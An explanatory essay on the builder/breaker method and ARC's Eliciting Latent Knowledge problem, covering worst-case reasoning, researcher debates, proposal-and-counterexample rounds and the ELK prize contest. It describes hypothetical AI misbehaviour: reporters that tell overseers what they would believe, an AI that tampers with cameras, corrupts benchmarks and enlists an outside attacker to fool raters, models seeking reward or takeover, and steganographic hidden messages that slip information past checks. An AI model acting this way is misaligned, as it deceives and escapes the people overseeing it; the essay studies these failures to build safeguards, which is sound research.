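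The commenter replied that it depends on what you ask for. Nobody can guarantee good predictions in the worst case, but some methods guarantee low *regret*, which means doing almost as well as the best predictor in a given set. The commenter suggested that asking for an AI that doesn't deliberately kill you may be a similarly modest demand, but admitted that this remains to be seen. ELK is modest in one respect, since the reporter only has to report what the predictor knows and doesn't have to be right about the diamond.

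The same discussion also explains how a worst-case problem can be both easier to study and harder to solve. Let *f*(*m*, *w*) measure how well method *m* does in world *w*. A method's worst score is never higher than its average score:

min over *w* of *f*(*m*, *w*) ≤ average over *w* of *f*(*m*, *w*)

A method that scores well enough in the worst world also scores well enough on average, but a method with a good average can still do terribly in some worlds. A method's worst score may be easier to work out than its average, since one bad world can be enough to show that the method fails. But ELK requires the worst score to reach a fixed level, and there may be no method that meets this requirement.

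Christiano's best answer is that the work would be useful even if it didn't produce a worst-case solution. He finds that people in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or get a clear picture of why they can't. Even work on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, has led to results about why the question is so hard to answer. Christiano and colleagues expect similar benefits from a failed search for an ELK solution, because experimenters would know which breakdowns to watch for and would have a list of alternative training strategies ready if the usual ones stopped working.

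### "Nobody would train a model like that"

Christiano concedes that the failure stories also involve models that no one expects to see, such as one that deduces everything from a list of axioms, but he expects powerful models to take steps that resemble logical deduction or Bayesian updating as part of a messier whole. He also hasn't seen any alignment scheme that works *because* a model is complicated. A bigger, messier model is more likely to have some neurons that people can easily understand, but people are less likely to be able to understand all of it. If a scheme worked for simple models and failed for complex ones, he would start with the simple ones and then move on.

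Christiano and colleagues add that it would be odd if a reporter worked in realistic predictors but failed in a Bayes net, where one can at least describe what an honest reporter would do. They tried several other simple test cases and found that similar counterexamples applied to all of them.

A reader of the ELK report noticed a gap in this reasoning. If messier models are harder, the Bayes net is not the worst case, and a method that handles it may still fail elsewhere. Christiano and colleagues treat the simple cases as a first test, after which they would consider messier systems and eventually run experiments. Passing this test would therefore prove little about a method, though failing it is more informative if real networks share the cause of the failure.

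The reply is weaker on how training selects between models. Particular tendencies of gradient descent might help the builder even if complexity itself doesn't. Perhaps networks trained on a lot of ordinary data reliably learn the direct translator, for reasons that a Bayes net doesn't capture. A builder in the worst-case game can't rely on this without an argument for it, which may be hard to find through theory alone.

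### Turner and Demski

The alignment researcher Alex Turner made this kind of complaint in the comments on Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. He thought the game leads researchers to "repeatedly condition on speculative dangers" until they are searching a tiny, contorted part of the solution space and have lost touch with the real problem.

Turner's example was an AI that people reward for approaching a diamond but not for approaching other objects. A breaker will point out that the rewards are equally consistent with the AI caring about diamonds and with it caring about getting rewards. Turner conjectured that a network which had first learned from ordinary data and from imitating people would not have a detailed model of its own training. If the first rewards strengthened its concept of a diamond, that concept would increasingly guide its behaviour, and later training would never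 make it care about reward. He admitted that he might be wrong. He complained that researchers hear the counterexample and conclude that basic reinforcement learning (training on rewards) won't work, when they should ask under what conditions the AI would come to model the feedback process. They may throw away the most promising solutions by giving up the simple approach too early.

Demski replied that Turner's conjecture was a perfectly good move for the builder. He thinks of the game as a search in which each round improves the players' estimate of how promising an area is, and they can return to areas they had left. He thinks people who treat every counterexample as conclusive are playing badly, and admitted he might do so himself. Turner accepted the distinction between the game and bad play, and said he had been criticising the game as he remembered people playing it. His main point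 was that players concentrate on arguments when they could settle some of their uncertainty by experiment.

Demski had already described a version of the game without the worst-case rule. The builder argues that a plan will *probably* work and states the assumptions behind that claim. The breaker still looks for counterexamples, but the players ask how probable each one is. Suppose a builder assumes that at least one of several coins will come up heads, and the breaker answers that they might all come up tails. With ten coins the chance is 1 in 1,024, which could be unacceptable if the stakes are high enough. With a billion coins the chance is small enough to ignore. In the worst-case game, the players would instead have to decide whether a billion tails is "plausible" at all.

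Demski also suggests counting a plan's *safety margin*, the number of confident assumptions that could turn out false without destroying the case for the plan. Suppose there are three separate arguments for safety, one using assumptions A and B, one using B and C, and one using A and C. If any one assumption fails, one argument still holds, so the margin is 1. He warns that people could easily raise the number by accepting weaker arguments.

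Demski said that when the breaker exposes a testable assumption, the builder can respond by testing it. But he admitted to a bias against such tests, because he doesn't see how to generalise with much confidence from today's systems to far more capable ones. He compared generalising this way to guessing the landscape beyond the next hill by examining only this side.

By this point they mostly agreed about the game, but they still disagreed about neural networks and did not settle the matter. Demski thought that a large enough network might contain, by chance and before any training, small parts that already model the training process, so that training would have to select against them specifically. Turner expected early training to build simple features first, such as detectors for edges in an image, which would then steer what the network learned next. He didn't deny that an AI might eventually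 model its training and deceive people. Demski said he would consider the problem basically solved if someone found a measure of simplicity that reliably excluded models of the training process, but as far as he knew nobody had. Turner objected that Demski's argument would count against every possible way of scoring a model, even a perfect one, and he didn't think Demski believed that. Another reply in the thread accepted that conclusion.

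Some test results carry over to future systems much better than others. In *My research methodology*, Christiano says that if the models of 2021 can do a certain task, future models probably can too. A builder who needs to know that a model *can* learn something may therefore test it now. Turner's builder needs to know that a model will *not* come to represent its own training, and a larger model might do so even if today's does not. Testing today's model is still worthwhile, because finding that it does represent its training would be strong evidence against the plan. Finding that it does not would help a builder in the probabilistic game more than one in the worst-case game.

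### What researchers said in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 Christiano, the head of ARC, wanted only a bit of alignment effort to go into this kind of search for fundamentally new methods. In *Returning to ARC* he says the large majority should go into scientific understanding, which he thinks he underrated in 2016. He describes ARC's research as the most promising single backup plan in case ordinary methods fail. He puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20 to 30 per cent. By "break down" he means that nobody could use them to get competitive work out of an AI without the AI taking over.

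He still argues that researchers should prepare for that case in advance. If existing methods fail, other safety work might give people more months or years, but they would spend much of that time dealing with immediate threats. He also doesn't expect people to learn much from the failures. He sees no important conceptual difference between a model that tries to get a reward by breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a model that tries to take over the US government.

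Christiano also gave the strongest argument against demanding a worst-case solution. In a reply to a commenter, he wrote that existing methods could fairly likely work all the way to broadly superhuman AI, but that an AI might take over anyway because developers had implemented them badly. He called this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. A new method designed for the worst case would do little to help developers who fail to use existing methods properly.

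He gave ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. This estimate covers one organisation and a particular technical plan, so it should not be read as a reduction of his 2021 odds, which were about whether anyone could find a strategy without a plausible failure and had no deadline.

The meaning of "worst case" has also shifted. In the ELK game, it meant the worst way in which a model might turn out to think. *Heuristic explanations*, the entry on ARC's agenda in the 2025 directory of technical safety research, still lists its target as the "Worst Case", but in a talk called *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton uses the term for the rare bad behaviour of a given model. If a model behaves catastrophically on fewer than one input in a billion, a developer who runs a billion tests may well miss this behaviour, which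 may become much more common when the inputs change.

ARC's current methods also involve averages. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, published on ARC's website in 2026, gives one researcher's personal account of them. According to this account, ARC wants to predict a network's behaviour from its weights at least as well as one could by running it on samples. The prediction has to be good on average over networks with random weights. A trained network isn't random, so ARC hopes to turn a worst-case problem into an average-case one by describing the network as a typical example of some other, more structured collection.

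Scrambling may be impossible to overcome in the worst case. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs for each input. Studying a network's weights would be hopeless if someone had scrambled them like this. ARC proposes to watch training and record each new structure as it appears. In effect, the builder has asked for more information than the breaker's test case originally allowed. The researcher admits that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this step, and says that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

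Others have lost confidence in the agenda as a whole. David Matolcsi, who was a theoretical researcher at ARC for a little more than a year, gives his reasons in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). ARC recommended his posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans.

### When to use the standard

The worst-case standard suits a problem when the failure is unmistakable and catastrophic, and when something will actively look for any gap the method leaves. It is also more useful when researchers can't wait for evidence because the failure may first appear in a system too powerful to correct. The problem must also have simple cases that preserve the difficulty, or researchers will learn little about real systems from the breaker's examples. ELK meets the first two conditions well, at least in its narrow form. Researchers still dispute whether it meets the last, because a Bayes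 net leaves out how real training chooses between reporters.

The worst-case standard is a poor fit when failure is a matter of degree, as with a bridge that can carry only so much weight. It also doesn't suit a team that has to choose the safest available method for a system it will release next month, because ruling out every option doesn't tell the team which one to use. If a counterexample depends on a claim about networks that someone can test this year, and the result is likely to hold for later systems, the players should run the test before abandoning the proposal. If the result might not hold, Demski's probabilistic game is a reasonable compromise. It keeps the breaker's counterexamples but lets the builder argue that some are too unlikely to matter.

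## Playing the rounds: proposals and counterexamples in the ELK report

Much of the ELK report consists of rounds of the game, and none of the strategies in them works in the worst case. Christiano and colleagues divide each round into five steps.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case in which the strategy might fail.
3. The builder says which reporter they hope the strategy will produce in that test case.
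4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that it might produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible, either by asking for details until a contradiction turns up or by arguing that training would produce the good reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument in step 5, the breaker goes back to step 2 and looks for another test case. If the breaker wins, the builder goes back to step 1 with a new strategy. But often the players first return to step 3 so the builder can improve the good reporter, perhaps by borrowing an idea from the bad one. They move on only when neither can improve their reporter further.

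### Better labels

The first strategy, training on easy questions, has already failed because the human simulator gets every label right. In the next three strategies, the builder looks for labels that the simulator would get wrong.

In the second round, the builder puts a trusted person in charge of the SmartVault. This operator tries to fool an observer who sees only the video and the actions, and the operator, rather than the observer, then labels the data. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with a hundred software flaws that a person could think of if they went looking. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around flaw 9. The observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that copies the observer's reasoning now gets the label wrong, while the direct translator gets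 it right if the predictor detected the trick.

The breaker answers with a reporter that still reasons like a human, but more thoroughly. The observer would understand the plan if the operator explained it, since it uses only ideas that people already have. So the new reporter checks for all hundred flaws and finds the signs of flaw 9. It can't check everything, because some things are too hard to work out even with the right knowledge. If the operator writes a text and encrypts it, for example, an observer identical to the operator might need exponentially long to discover what it says. The breaker therefore claims only that the reporter reasons as well as it can from the predicted video. It will miss some tricks, but only those that the predictor also missed. The direct translator gets these wrong too, so nothing in the training data favours it any more.

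The two reporters give different answers once the SmartVault uses knowledge that no human has. Suppose it corrupts the camera's memory through an effect in the transistors that human physics doesn't cover. The direct translator reports the tampering, but the improved simulator does not, because the human model of the world contains nothing that corresponds to the attack. A builder could object that the simulator has to imagine a very strange operator who hit on this attack by luck and has no idea what it did. The ELK report agrees that this isn't the most likely explanation of the data, but a model that was never trained on anything so improbable might still answer that way. The report adds that the most likely explanation could be worse, for instance that someone has killed the operator and a more intelligent AI is making the decisions.

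In the third round, the builder proposes using AI to teach people what they don't know. AI assistants help the operator consider new hypotheses and learn new things, and the operator uses this knowledge to invent tricks that the improved simulator can't follow. Nobody knows how to train such assistants safely, though researchers have proposed several methods, such as debate. Christiano and colleagues assume that the assistants are honest and do science as well as they can, so the counterexample doesn't depend on this training problem, and the builder can't escape it by designing better assistants.

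The breaker objects to the amount of computation required, as in the AlphaFold comparison. Science has to proceed through steps that people understand and gradient descent does not, so there is no particular reason why both should reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. The bad reporter now reasons as well as it can with the best human-understandable model of the world that the assistants can produce within the training budget. Its answers all appear correct during training, but it fails when the SmartVault uses something that the human-understandable model lacks. The builder could still win by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can learn, but the ELK report describes no way to show this.

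In the fourth round, the builder stops relying on science and lets people use the results of gradient descent. This strategy is *imitative generalisation*, the third of Christiano's examples from *My research methodology*. A search procedure considers changes to the human model of the world, predicts how well a person who adopted each change would forecast the video, and picks the change that leads to the best forecasts. People then use the new model to operate the SmartVault and label the results. The builder hopes that they learn about transistors and keep their old understanding of diamonds and robbers.

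In the worst case, the model that forecasts best may have no concept of diamonds or robbers at all. The old names could also remain but refer to different things, which is worse if nobody notices. This is the ontology mismatch. People can use the model to forecast very well what the camera will show, but they can't use it to label anything else.

Christiano and colleagues still see hope for the builder. They compare the builder's situation to receiving the code of our universe from aliens who simulate it, along with the program that turns the simulation into video. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover that code, but once people had it, they might need only a few years to work out which parts correspond to ordinary objects. The right correspondence might just "click into place". But the builder has to describe how people would recognise it for any model the breaker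 might present, which is the original problem again. A correct reporter should exist, but a naive search for it might find a human simulator instead.

This last counterexample is harder to picture than the others. The usual illustration is an AI that thinks in atoms while people think in solid objects, but the report considers such a clean difference unlikely. It also describes a hypothetical AI that forecasts society from alien principles about how ideas spread, without referring to what individual people believe. The report's main concern is a messy mismatch that people have no good words for. It gives the example of large language models, which contain some structures that researchers recognise and many that they don't. A builder could reasonably ask for more detail, since unfamiliar structures may turn out to be familiar concepts that nobody has identified yet. The report accepts this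 possibility, which gives the builder some hope in practice but not in the worst-case game.

### Penalties on the reporter

Better labels alone did not separate the two reporters, so the builder turns to regularisers. A regulariser adds a penalty to the reporter's errors, and training minimises the sum.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people label 10,000 questions and get 1 per cent wrong, while the predictor always has the right answer. The direct translator disagrees with 100 labels. The human simulator copies the mistakes and disagrees with none, so it fits the labels better. If the labels are perfect, neither reporter makes a mistake and they tie. Suppose each disagreement counts as one point, each 100 lines of program adds another, and the reporter with the lower total is selected. If the translator has 2,000 lines and the simulator 5,000, the simulator is selected under the flawed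 labels, by 50 points to 120, and the translator under perfect labels, by 20 points to 50.

| Invented case | Direct translator | Human simulator | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 wrong labels | 100 + 20 = 120 | 0 + 50 = 50 | Human simulator |
| Perfect labels | 0 + 20 = 20 | 0 + 50 = 50 | Direct translator |
| Perfect labels, but the translator needs 8,000 lines | 0 + 80 = 80 | 0 + 50 = 50 | Human simulator |

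In the second case the penalty breaks the tie in the translator's favour. With these numbers, it would also make up for as many as 29 wrong labels, or just under 0.3 per cent. Christiano and colleagues expect any strategy that favours the translator on perfect data to have a "margin of error" like this, which is one reason they mostly ignore human mistakes. A cautious builder would try to have no wrong labels, which takes an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 for 10,000 labels and well below 1 in a billion for a billion labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising only answers that people are confident are wrong, training an AI critic to point out what the labellers may have overlooked, and rechecking the few labels that influence the reporter most. They think human mistakes are easier to deal with than the tie itself.

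The third case in the table is the breaker's reply to a penalty on *complexity*, which is that the translator may be a longer program than the simulator. The simulator has to contain the whole human model of the world, but its length depends only on that model. The translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor, but this takes more code as the predictor becomes larger and stranger, with no obvious limit. If the question is how many people are in the room, the translation may be short when the predictor represents the room as solid bodies, longer when it uses molecules, and longer still with atoms or fields. The physical world is only so complex, so this kind of mismatch can't lengthen the translation forever, but the ELK report predicts that other kinds will lengthen it too. The builder can make the translator's task smaller by training a separate reporter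 for a single question, such as where the diamonds are, but the breaker can respond by making the predictor bigger again.

Penalizing *computation time* might favor the translator, which could be faster than the simulator even if it is longer. The translator can look up what the predictor has already computed, while the simulator has to do inference in the human model to answer even one question. The breaker begins as before, with a predictor so large (10 trillion variables, say) that looking things up takes a long time. This time the builder has a good reply. The simulator is supposed to reason as well as it can, which may also take a very long time, and only the translator can reuse the predictor's work. If this saving grows with the predictor, the translator could remain faster.

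Whether it does depends on the training questions. If they require only easy reasoning, the simulator's computation stays fixed, and the translator becomes slower than the simulator once the predictor is large enough. The questions have to be hard for the simulator but easy for the translator, and some hard questions, such as those about an encrypted message, could be too hard for both. The builder would need a dataset full of questions on which translation saves a lot of time and no easier improvement to the simulator saves as much. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out that somebody will find one, and they say this counterexample offers much more hope than the earlier ones. Under the five steps, the breaker has beaten the strategy as stated, and a builder would next describe the dataset.

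A third penalty depends on which parts of the predictor the reporter uses. The predictor computes the video last, and a reporter shouldn't need to wait for the video to say where the diamond is. The builder therefore penalizes the reporter for all the computation the predictor needed to produce the variables the reporter reads. The penalty also covers the reporter's own computation, since otherwise the reporter could read only the inputs and redo the rest itself. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen rips after the thief has gone. The translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator has to wait until the end of the video, because the rip determines what people will believe.

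To beat this penalty, the breaker designs a reporter that reads the predictor's variables from the beginning and stops as soon as it finds an argument that settles the answer. The builder can go back to step 3 and give the direct translator the same trick, so that it stops once it finds an argument that the diamond is really in the room. But the bad reporter can stop even sooner, because it accepts an argument that *either* the diamond will be in the room *or* people will believe it is. Suppose a very competent thief first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, it isn't yet clear whether there will be a theft, but it is clear that nobody will notice one, so the bad reporter already answers that the diamond is safe.

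A builder can extend the idea with two more penalties. One of them targets reporters that would work with many different predictors. A translator works with only one particular predictor. It might test for a diamond by checking whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, and this test becomes meaningless if the predictor changes. The human simulator reads only the actions and the video, so it works with almost any predictor. The breaker defeats the penalty with a simulator that memorises its own predictor and outputs nonsense when paired with a different one. Memorising a complicated predictor would make the simulator long, but a predictor that simulates atoms can be enormous and still follow a few simple laws, which take little space to memorise. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* acknowledges that such a predictor also has to describe the people in the room, which is not simple, and does not treat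 the question as completely settled.

The other penalty compares the reporter's answers across many situations. Christiano and colleagues work through a case in which the SmartVault takes an innocent-looking action *X*, such as repeatedly reading the same memory location. The predictor knows that after *X* there is a 49 per cent chance of camera tampering and a 1 per cent chance that the SmartVault stops the thief. People think both chances are 1 per cent. The camera therefore shows a safe diamond about half the time. Based on human beliefs, the human simulator treats tampering and a successful defence as equally likely explanations, so it reports each in about 25 per cent of all cases, but hardly ever both together. If the two events were independent, they would coincide in about 6 per cent of cases. The direct translator reports 49 per cent and 1 per cent, and both together in about 0.5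 per cent, as expected by chance. A penalty on suspicious correlations would therefore count against the simulator.

The bad reporter can learn to fake the right correlations, but to do so it must identify where human beliefs are wrong. The obvious way is to run the huge predictor many times, which would take more computation than honest translation. The breaker instead proposes using a medium-sized model. If the human model has size *N* and the predictor 10¹² × *N*, a model of size 2*N* may be good enough to expose the human errors, and running it takes comparatively little computation. The ELK report calls its general argument against this penalty "very far from watertight".

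### How a breaker finds the next counterexample

The bad reporters look different, but the breaker finds most of them by asking what would do perfectly on the training the builder has just described. The easy questions reward a reporter for predicting the observer's answers. Labels supplied by the operator reward reasoning good enough to catch the operator's tricks. A consistency check rewards answers that look consistent. In each case the breaker assumes that the model does exactly what it is trained for, then looks for a situation where this differs from telling the truth. Demski makes the general point in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* that feedback may fit what we are trying to teach, but will also fit a model that has learned exactly how the feedback is produced.

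Demski applies the move to a proposal from outside the ELK report. An AI that gets feedback only on its current situation can never learn that corrupting its feedback is bad, because the corrupted feedback would indicate that all is well. Tom Everitt and colleagues suggested also giving feedback on other situations, so that people could imagine an AI that manipulates its feedback and give that situation a low score. This helps a great deal, but the breaker can object that if the judges are people in some other situation, the AI might try to manipulate them.

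A breaker saves time by first looking for a counterexample to a whole class of strategies. There are many ways to penalise complexity, such as stopping training early or shrinking the network's weights, but Christiano and colleagues don't choose among them because a very large predictor defeats essentially all of them. They also prefer a simulator that builds its own model of human reasoning, because a counterexample that assumes less is harder for the builder to avoid with a small repair. A real reporter would more probably reuse the predictor's knowledge of people, but if a builder found a way to block that, the reporter could still build its own model.

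Either player can ask for detail. In *My research methodology*, Christiano does this to his own story about an AI that fools its human raters. To explain how it fools them, he suggests that it might change some configuration files to create a security hole and send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. To explain why hacked cameras would lead to a higher rating, he supposes that the AI's task was to design a new computing cluster, and that it corrupts the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance. He might also specify the algorithm, down to what share of the budget goes to human ratings. Each detail makes the story less likely, but the purpose is to find out whether the story is coherent.

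Sometimes a breaker's story fails, as with Christiano's atom-by-atom simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. The breaker then has to withdraw the story and identify the argument that made it seem like a counterexample. Here the argument was about model length. People can't forecast the video without the low-level facts. Once they have those facts, adding an account of how atoms make up a diamond makes the model longer and less probable without improving its forecasts. Nothing in the search therefore favors including that account, which is what people need. The same argument applies to any model that is simpler than the human one or merely alien, so Christiano could repair the story without relying on atoms.

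When he has no new algorithm to try, Christiano examines the old stories in the same way, and occasionally he rules some out by adding an assumption about the world. One such assumption is the "strategy-stealing assumption", which includes the idea that an AI can keep people safe and fairly happy while it gathers influence on their behalf. In the comments on *My research methodology*, one reader thought alignment researchers are far too reluctant to add assumptions like this. The reader suspected that the reluctance comes from machine learning, where people prefer to assume nothing about the function they are trying to learn, and hence nothing about the AI's surroundings, such as the existence of a powerful oversight body. The reader has a point, since other people can at least check a stated assumption, but every added assumption also makes the result less of a worst-case solution.

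### When is a failure story good enough?

Christiano's answer to Rohin Shah, that a failure story is plausible until proven implausible, sets a low bar for such stories. It doesn't explain why Christiano had worked on iterated amplification for years when, as Shah pointed out, people had objected to it early on. They had asked, for example, how people who know only one of two languages could help an AI translate between them. Shah thought the story that later led Christiano to look for another algorithm was mostly a clearer and more general version of this objection.

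Christiano replied that he had probably always been able to tell some story about how iterated amplification might fail. Until mid-2017 he had thought that something like it could work without too many big changes. He had hoped that the learning could happen inside the process, with assistants dividing the work among themselves. But the intermediate results of learning are too large for the model to memorise and take too much computation to work out again each time. He also saw no clean line between a big change to an algorithm and a new algorithm. A builder may therefore sensibly keep a broken method and try to mend it, but under the rules may not call it a solution.

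Shah also worried that one objection seems to defeat every proposal. Nobody can fully control what a model learns or how it will behave in new circumstances. In the comments on *My research methodology*, he gave a template for this objection. You train a model with some algorithm but fail to think of circumstance *C*. The model learns a rule of thumb *H* that works in every case you considered but fails in *C*, and then *C* happens. For any algorithm there is presumably some *C* that its designers overlooked, so Shah asked why this objection doesn't rule out every algorithm from the start.

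Christiano said that he basically starts from this, then asks what about *H* and *C* leads the AI to kill you. His usual first step is to describe the kind of model that training has produced, which behaves well in training and could plausibly be deadly elsewhere. He then tries to refute his own story by looking for another model that does even better in training or is easier to learn. If he doesn't find one, he adds more detail to the story. He can't specify a billion parameters one by one, so after testing the story a limited number of times, he accepts it as plausible enough.

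The human simulator passes this test. *H* is the rule "answer what a person would believe", *C* is tampering that no person could notice, and the harm follows because the search for plans will favour such tampering. Shah's template leaves these letters undefined, so a builder has nothing specific to dispute. Still, Christiano decides by feel when to stop adding detail, and he agreed that this takes discretion. Shah concluded that he couldn't yet use the method, though he meant this as a comment on his own abilities and not on the method. People who learn the game from its written rules are likely to have the same trouble, and working through many finished rounds is probably the best remedy.

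### Early game and late game

Demski distinguishes an *early game*, when plans and objections are very informal, from a *late game*, when both are very formal. Most of the rounds about labels belong to the early game. The builder says little more than "let AI assistants teach the operator", and the breaker replies with a paragraph about the resources this would take. The rounds about penalties are closer to the late game. Christiano and colleagues give pseudocode for each of the five penalties, and it matters exactly which computation counts toward a reporter's penalty.

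The breaker's work changes as the game goes on. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* gives the breaker two jobs. One is to show that an assumption is doubtful by giving a plausible case in which it is false. The other is to find a hole in the reasoning by giving a case in which all the assumptions are true and the outcome is still bad. The second job mostly comes later, because the builder must first write the assumptions down. Demski thinks a breaker who feels that a whole plan is doomed, but can find only technical faults in it, should point out those faults anyway. The builder can use the corrections if the feeling is wrong, and otherwise the breaker at least rules out successive versions of the plan.

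Demski also uses the early game to decide what needs defining. He suggests that players start with the whole problem of avoiding an AI catastrophe and play until they have a vague but plausible plan in plain English. Then they ask which of its words they would have to define before they could judge it. Words like "optimization", "agent" and "values" tend to recur. Players who start by defining them may produce definitions that no plan needs, but if they wait too long, they will end up arguing about words in the late game.

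Alex Turner, who had criticised the game, sketched a short exchange he would find productive. In it, the players narrow a general fear to a claim about networks that somebody could investigate. The breaker suggests that an AI trained on rewards might come to care about the rewards themselves. The builder thinks the risk is fairly low and still wants to use rewards. The breaker then asks which kind of training algorithm the builder has in mind. After the builder answers, the breaker asks about the danger that a small part of the network happens to pursue reward from the start.

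### Signs of bad play

A builder can avoid losing by never saying anything definite. Christiano and colleagues admit that the approach they were most excited about at the time comes close to this. It starts from the fact that both reporters will agree with common sense, for instance that a dropped object usually falls, but for different reasons. The translator agrees because the predictor contains some structure that makes objects fall, while the simulator agrees because it looks for stories that people would find consistent. If training could favour the first kind of reason, it would favour the translator. But they can't yet say what a reason is or how training would use it, so a breaker has no specific claim to find a counterexample to. A proposal that survives because it is vague has not passed a test, and the useful response is to ask the builder for one specific version, even a bad one.

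Breakers can also be evasive, for example by objecting that "the network might learn something strange," which is true of every network and which a builder can't refute. The breaker should specify the bad reporter and keep to that description while the builder asks questions. The breaker may change the story, as Christiano did with his atoms, after admitting that the first version failed, as long as the new one still leads to the same harm. If each answer introduces a different danger, the players have started several rounds at once and should take them one at a time.

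The most common mistake is probably the one Demski warned about, reading a counterexample as a prediction. A refuted method may still be useful, and Christiano and colleagues would use many of their own if they were given a powerful AI with little time to prepare. They would train many reporters, using different data and combinations of the penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter detected tampering. They reason that a reporter that fails will most likely act like a human simulator and so be too reassuring. A single alarm would then deserve attention even if every other reporter reported no tampering, unless someone had trained that reporter to raise alarms or to disagree for the sake of variety. They think this could plausibly work in practice when the only difficulty is an ontology mismatch, but would almost certainly fail for large enough models that learn or plan internally.

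## Inviting outsiders: the ELK contest and the posts around it

Until January 2022, the report's three authors and a few early readers made nearly all the moves in the ELK game. ARC then offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 to anyone who could continue it. ARC wanted ideas, but Karnofsky, who was on its board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest existed mostly to find researchers ARC might hire. At the time, ARC consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu.

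### The rules

A contest for solving ELK outright would probably have had no winner, so ARC offered prizes for partial progress. An entrant had to describe a training strategy that handled every counterexample on a published list, so that the breaker would have to add something new to the test case to defeat it. A strategy could win a prize even if the breaker then defeated it immediately.

The Alignment Research Center promised $5,000 for any entry that met this standard. The $50,000 prize was for a proposal that was new to ARC and seemed promising enough, or that required a new idea to break. Entrants could win an amount in between with a promising idea that ARC had already considered, or by giving a new counterexample to their own proposal. Paying for known ideas makes sense if the aim is to find people, since someone who comes up with a good idea independently has shown that they understand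 the game.

The list combined the difficulties from the rounds in the ELK report with two more about tampering:

- Some tampering looks innocent to people, and no later experiment reveals it, perhaps because the cameras and actuators are by then connected to a convincing simulation.
- As far as people can tell, this tampering has nothing in common with the kind they would catch.

These two respond to proposals that outsiders had made before the contest. ARC paid a total of $11,000 to four of those outsiders (David Dalrymple, Ramana Kumar, John Maxwell and Yonadav Shavit) and added the counterexamples to the list.

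The list could also grow during the contest. If several people sent in a similar idea, ARC could publish it with their names and a counterexample, which every later entry had to deal with. This spares the judges from refuting the same idea repeatedly and lets other contestants learn from each refutation, but two people with the same idea can get different results because one submitted it a week later.

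Entrants could email a rough outline and get one of five standard replies, ranging from "This qualifies" to "This definitely doesn't qualify", with one for outlines that ARC couldn't understand. ARC also promised to try to answer every question in the comments, however basic, unless there were too many. It suspected that better training data would not be enough, and preferred strategies whose training objective depends on what happens inside the model. Anyone proposing a new regulariser was supposed to work out at least one concrete case with all the listed features and confirm that the regulariser favoured the direct translator. This is probably the most useful advice in the rules, because it makes entrants try to break their own proposal before submitting it.

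An early version of the contest rules said that ARC might close entries before or after the end of January, depending on how many arrived. One reader replied that this made them much more hesitant to start, because they could only work on it a little at a time and might find the contest closed. ARC later set a deadline of 15 February. Anyone copying the design should set a fixed deadline at the start.

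People could also misunderstand what the builder controls. One outsider reduced ELK to a short program in which an agent sees one public fact and one secret fact, and the designer can neither look inside the agent nor influence its training. They concluded that the problem has no solution, which is true of their program. In ELK, however, the builder designs the training and may use anything inside the model. A sentence listing what each player may choose would have helped.

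### The results

ARC first judged the entries from before 14 January. These 30 proposals from 25 people earned $70,000 in awards of $5,000 to $20,000, according to Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Karnofsky's proposals would have earned another $15,000, but he couldn't accept a prize because he was on ARC's board.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. About 16 per cent of proposals won a prize, and another 12 per cent received an honourable mention. The prizes alone came to $250,000, an average of about $7,800 each. Nobody received $50,000, so ARC apparently didn't think any entry met its higher bar.

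ARC grouped about 90 per cent of the entries into families and gave the counterexample that defeats each one. Two are worth following in full, one because it was by far the most popular with the winners and the other because it tests a belief that many machine-learning researchers hold.

### A reporter that is useful to another AI

When a safe plan and a theft lead to the same predicted video, only the direct translator gives different answers for the two. So some entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, or depend more on the predictor's internal state.

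The breaker's reporter passes this test by answering at random. It uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed, picks one of the worlds that a person would consider possible after watching the video, and describes that world. Its answers about the two plans now differ, but the difference is unrelated to the theft.

The builder next requires answers to be useful as well as varied. A second AI uses the reporter's answers to perform a task, and training rewards the reporter when its answers help. In most of these entries the task was to guess the predictor's internal state, and in others it was to predict later observations or defend the sensors. Random answers shouldn't help much, because a second AI with limited computing power can't easily work backwards from them to the state that produced them.

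The breaker answers with hidden messages, or *steganography*. "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "On the pedestal is the diamond" mean the same thing, so the reporter can convey one bit by choosing between them. It can also hide information in its answers to questions whose answers people don't know. Suppose there are 100 independent questions of this kind, each with a 90 per cent chance that the true answer is "yes". An honest answer carries −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits, so all 100 carry about 47 bits. A reporter that ignores the truth and uses "yes" and "no" as a code can send up to 100 bits, which makes it more useful to the second AI than an honest reporter.

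ARC believed that such channels are essentially always available, so entries that failed in this way got only an honourable mention. Better entries tried to close the channels by allowing only a few possible answers, which removes the choice of wording, and by requiring the answers to be consistent with each other, so that the reporter can't invent each one separately.

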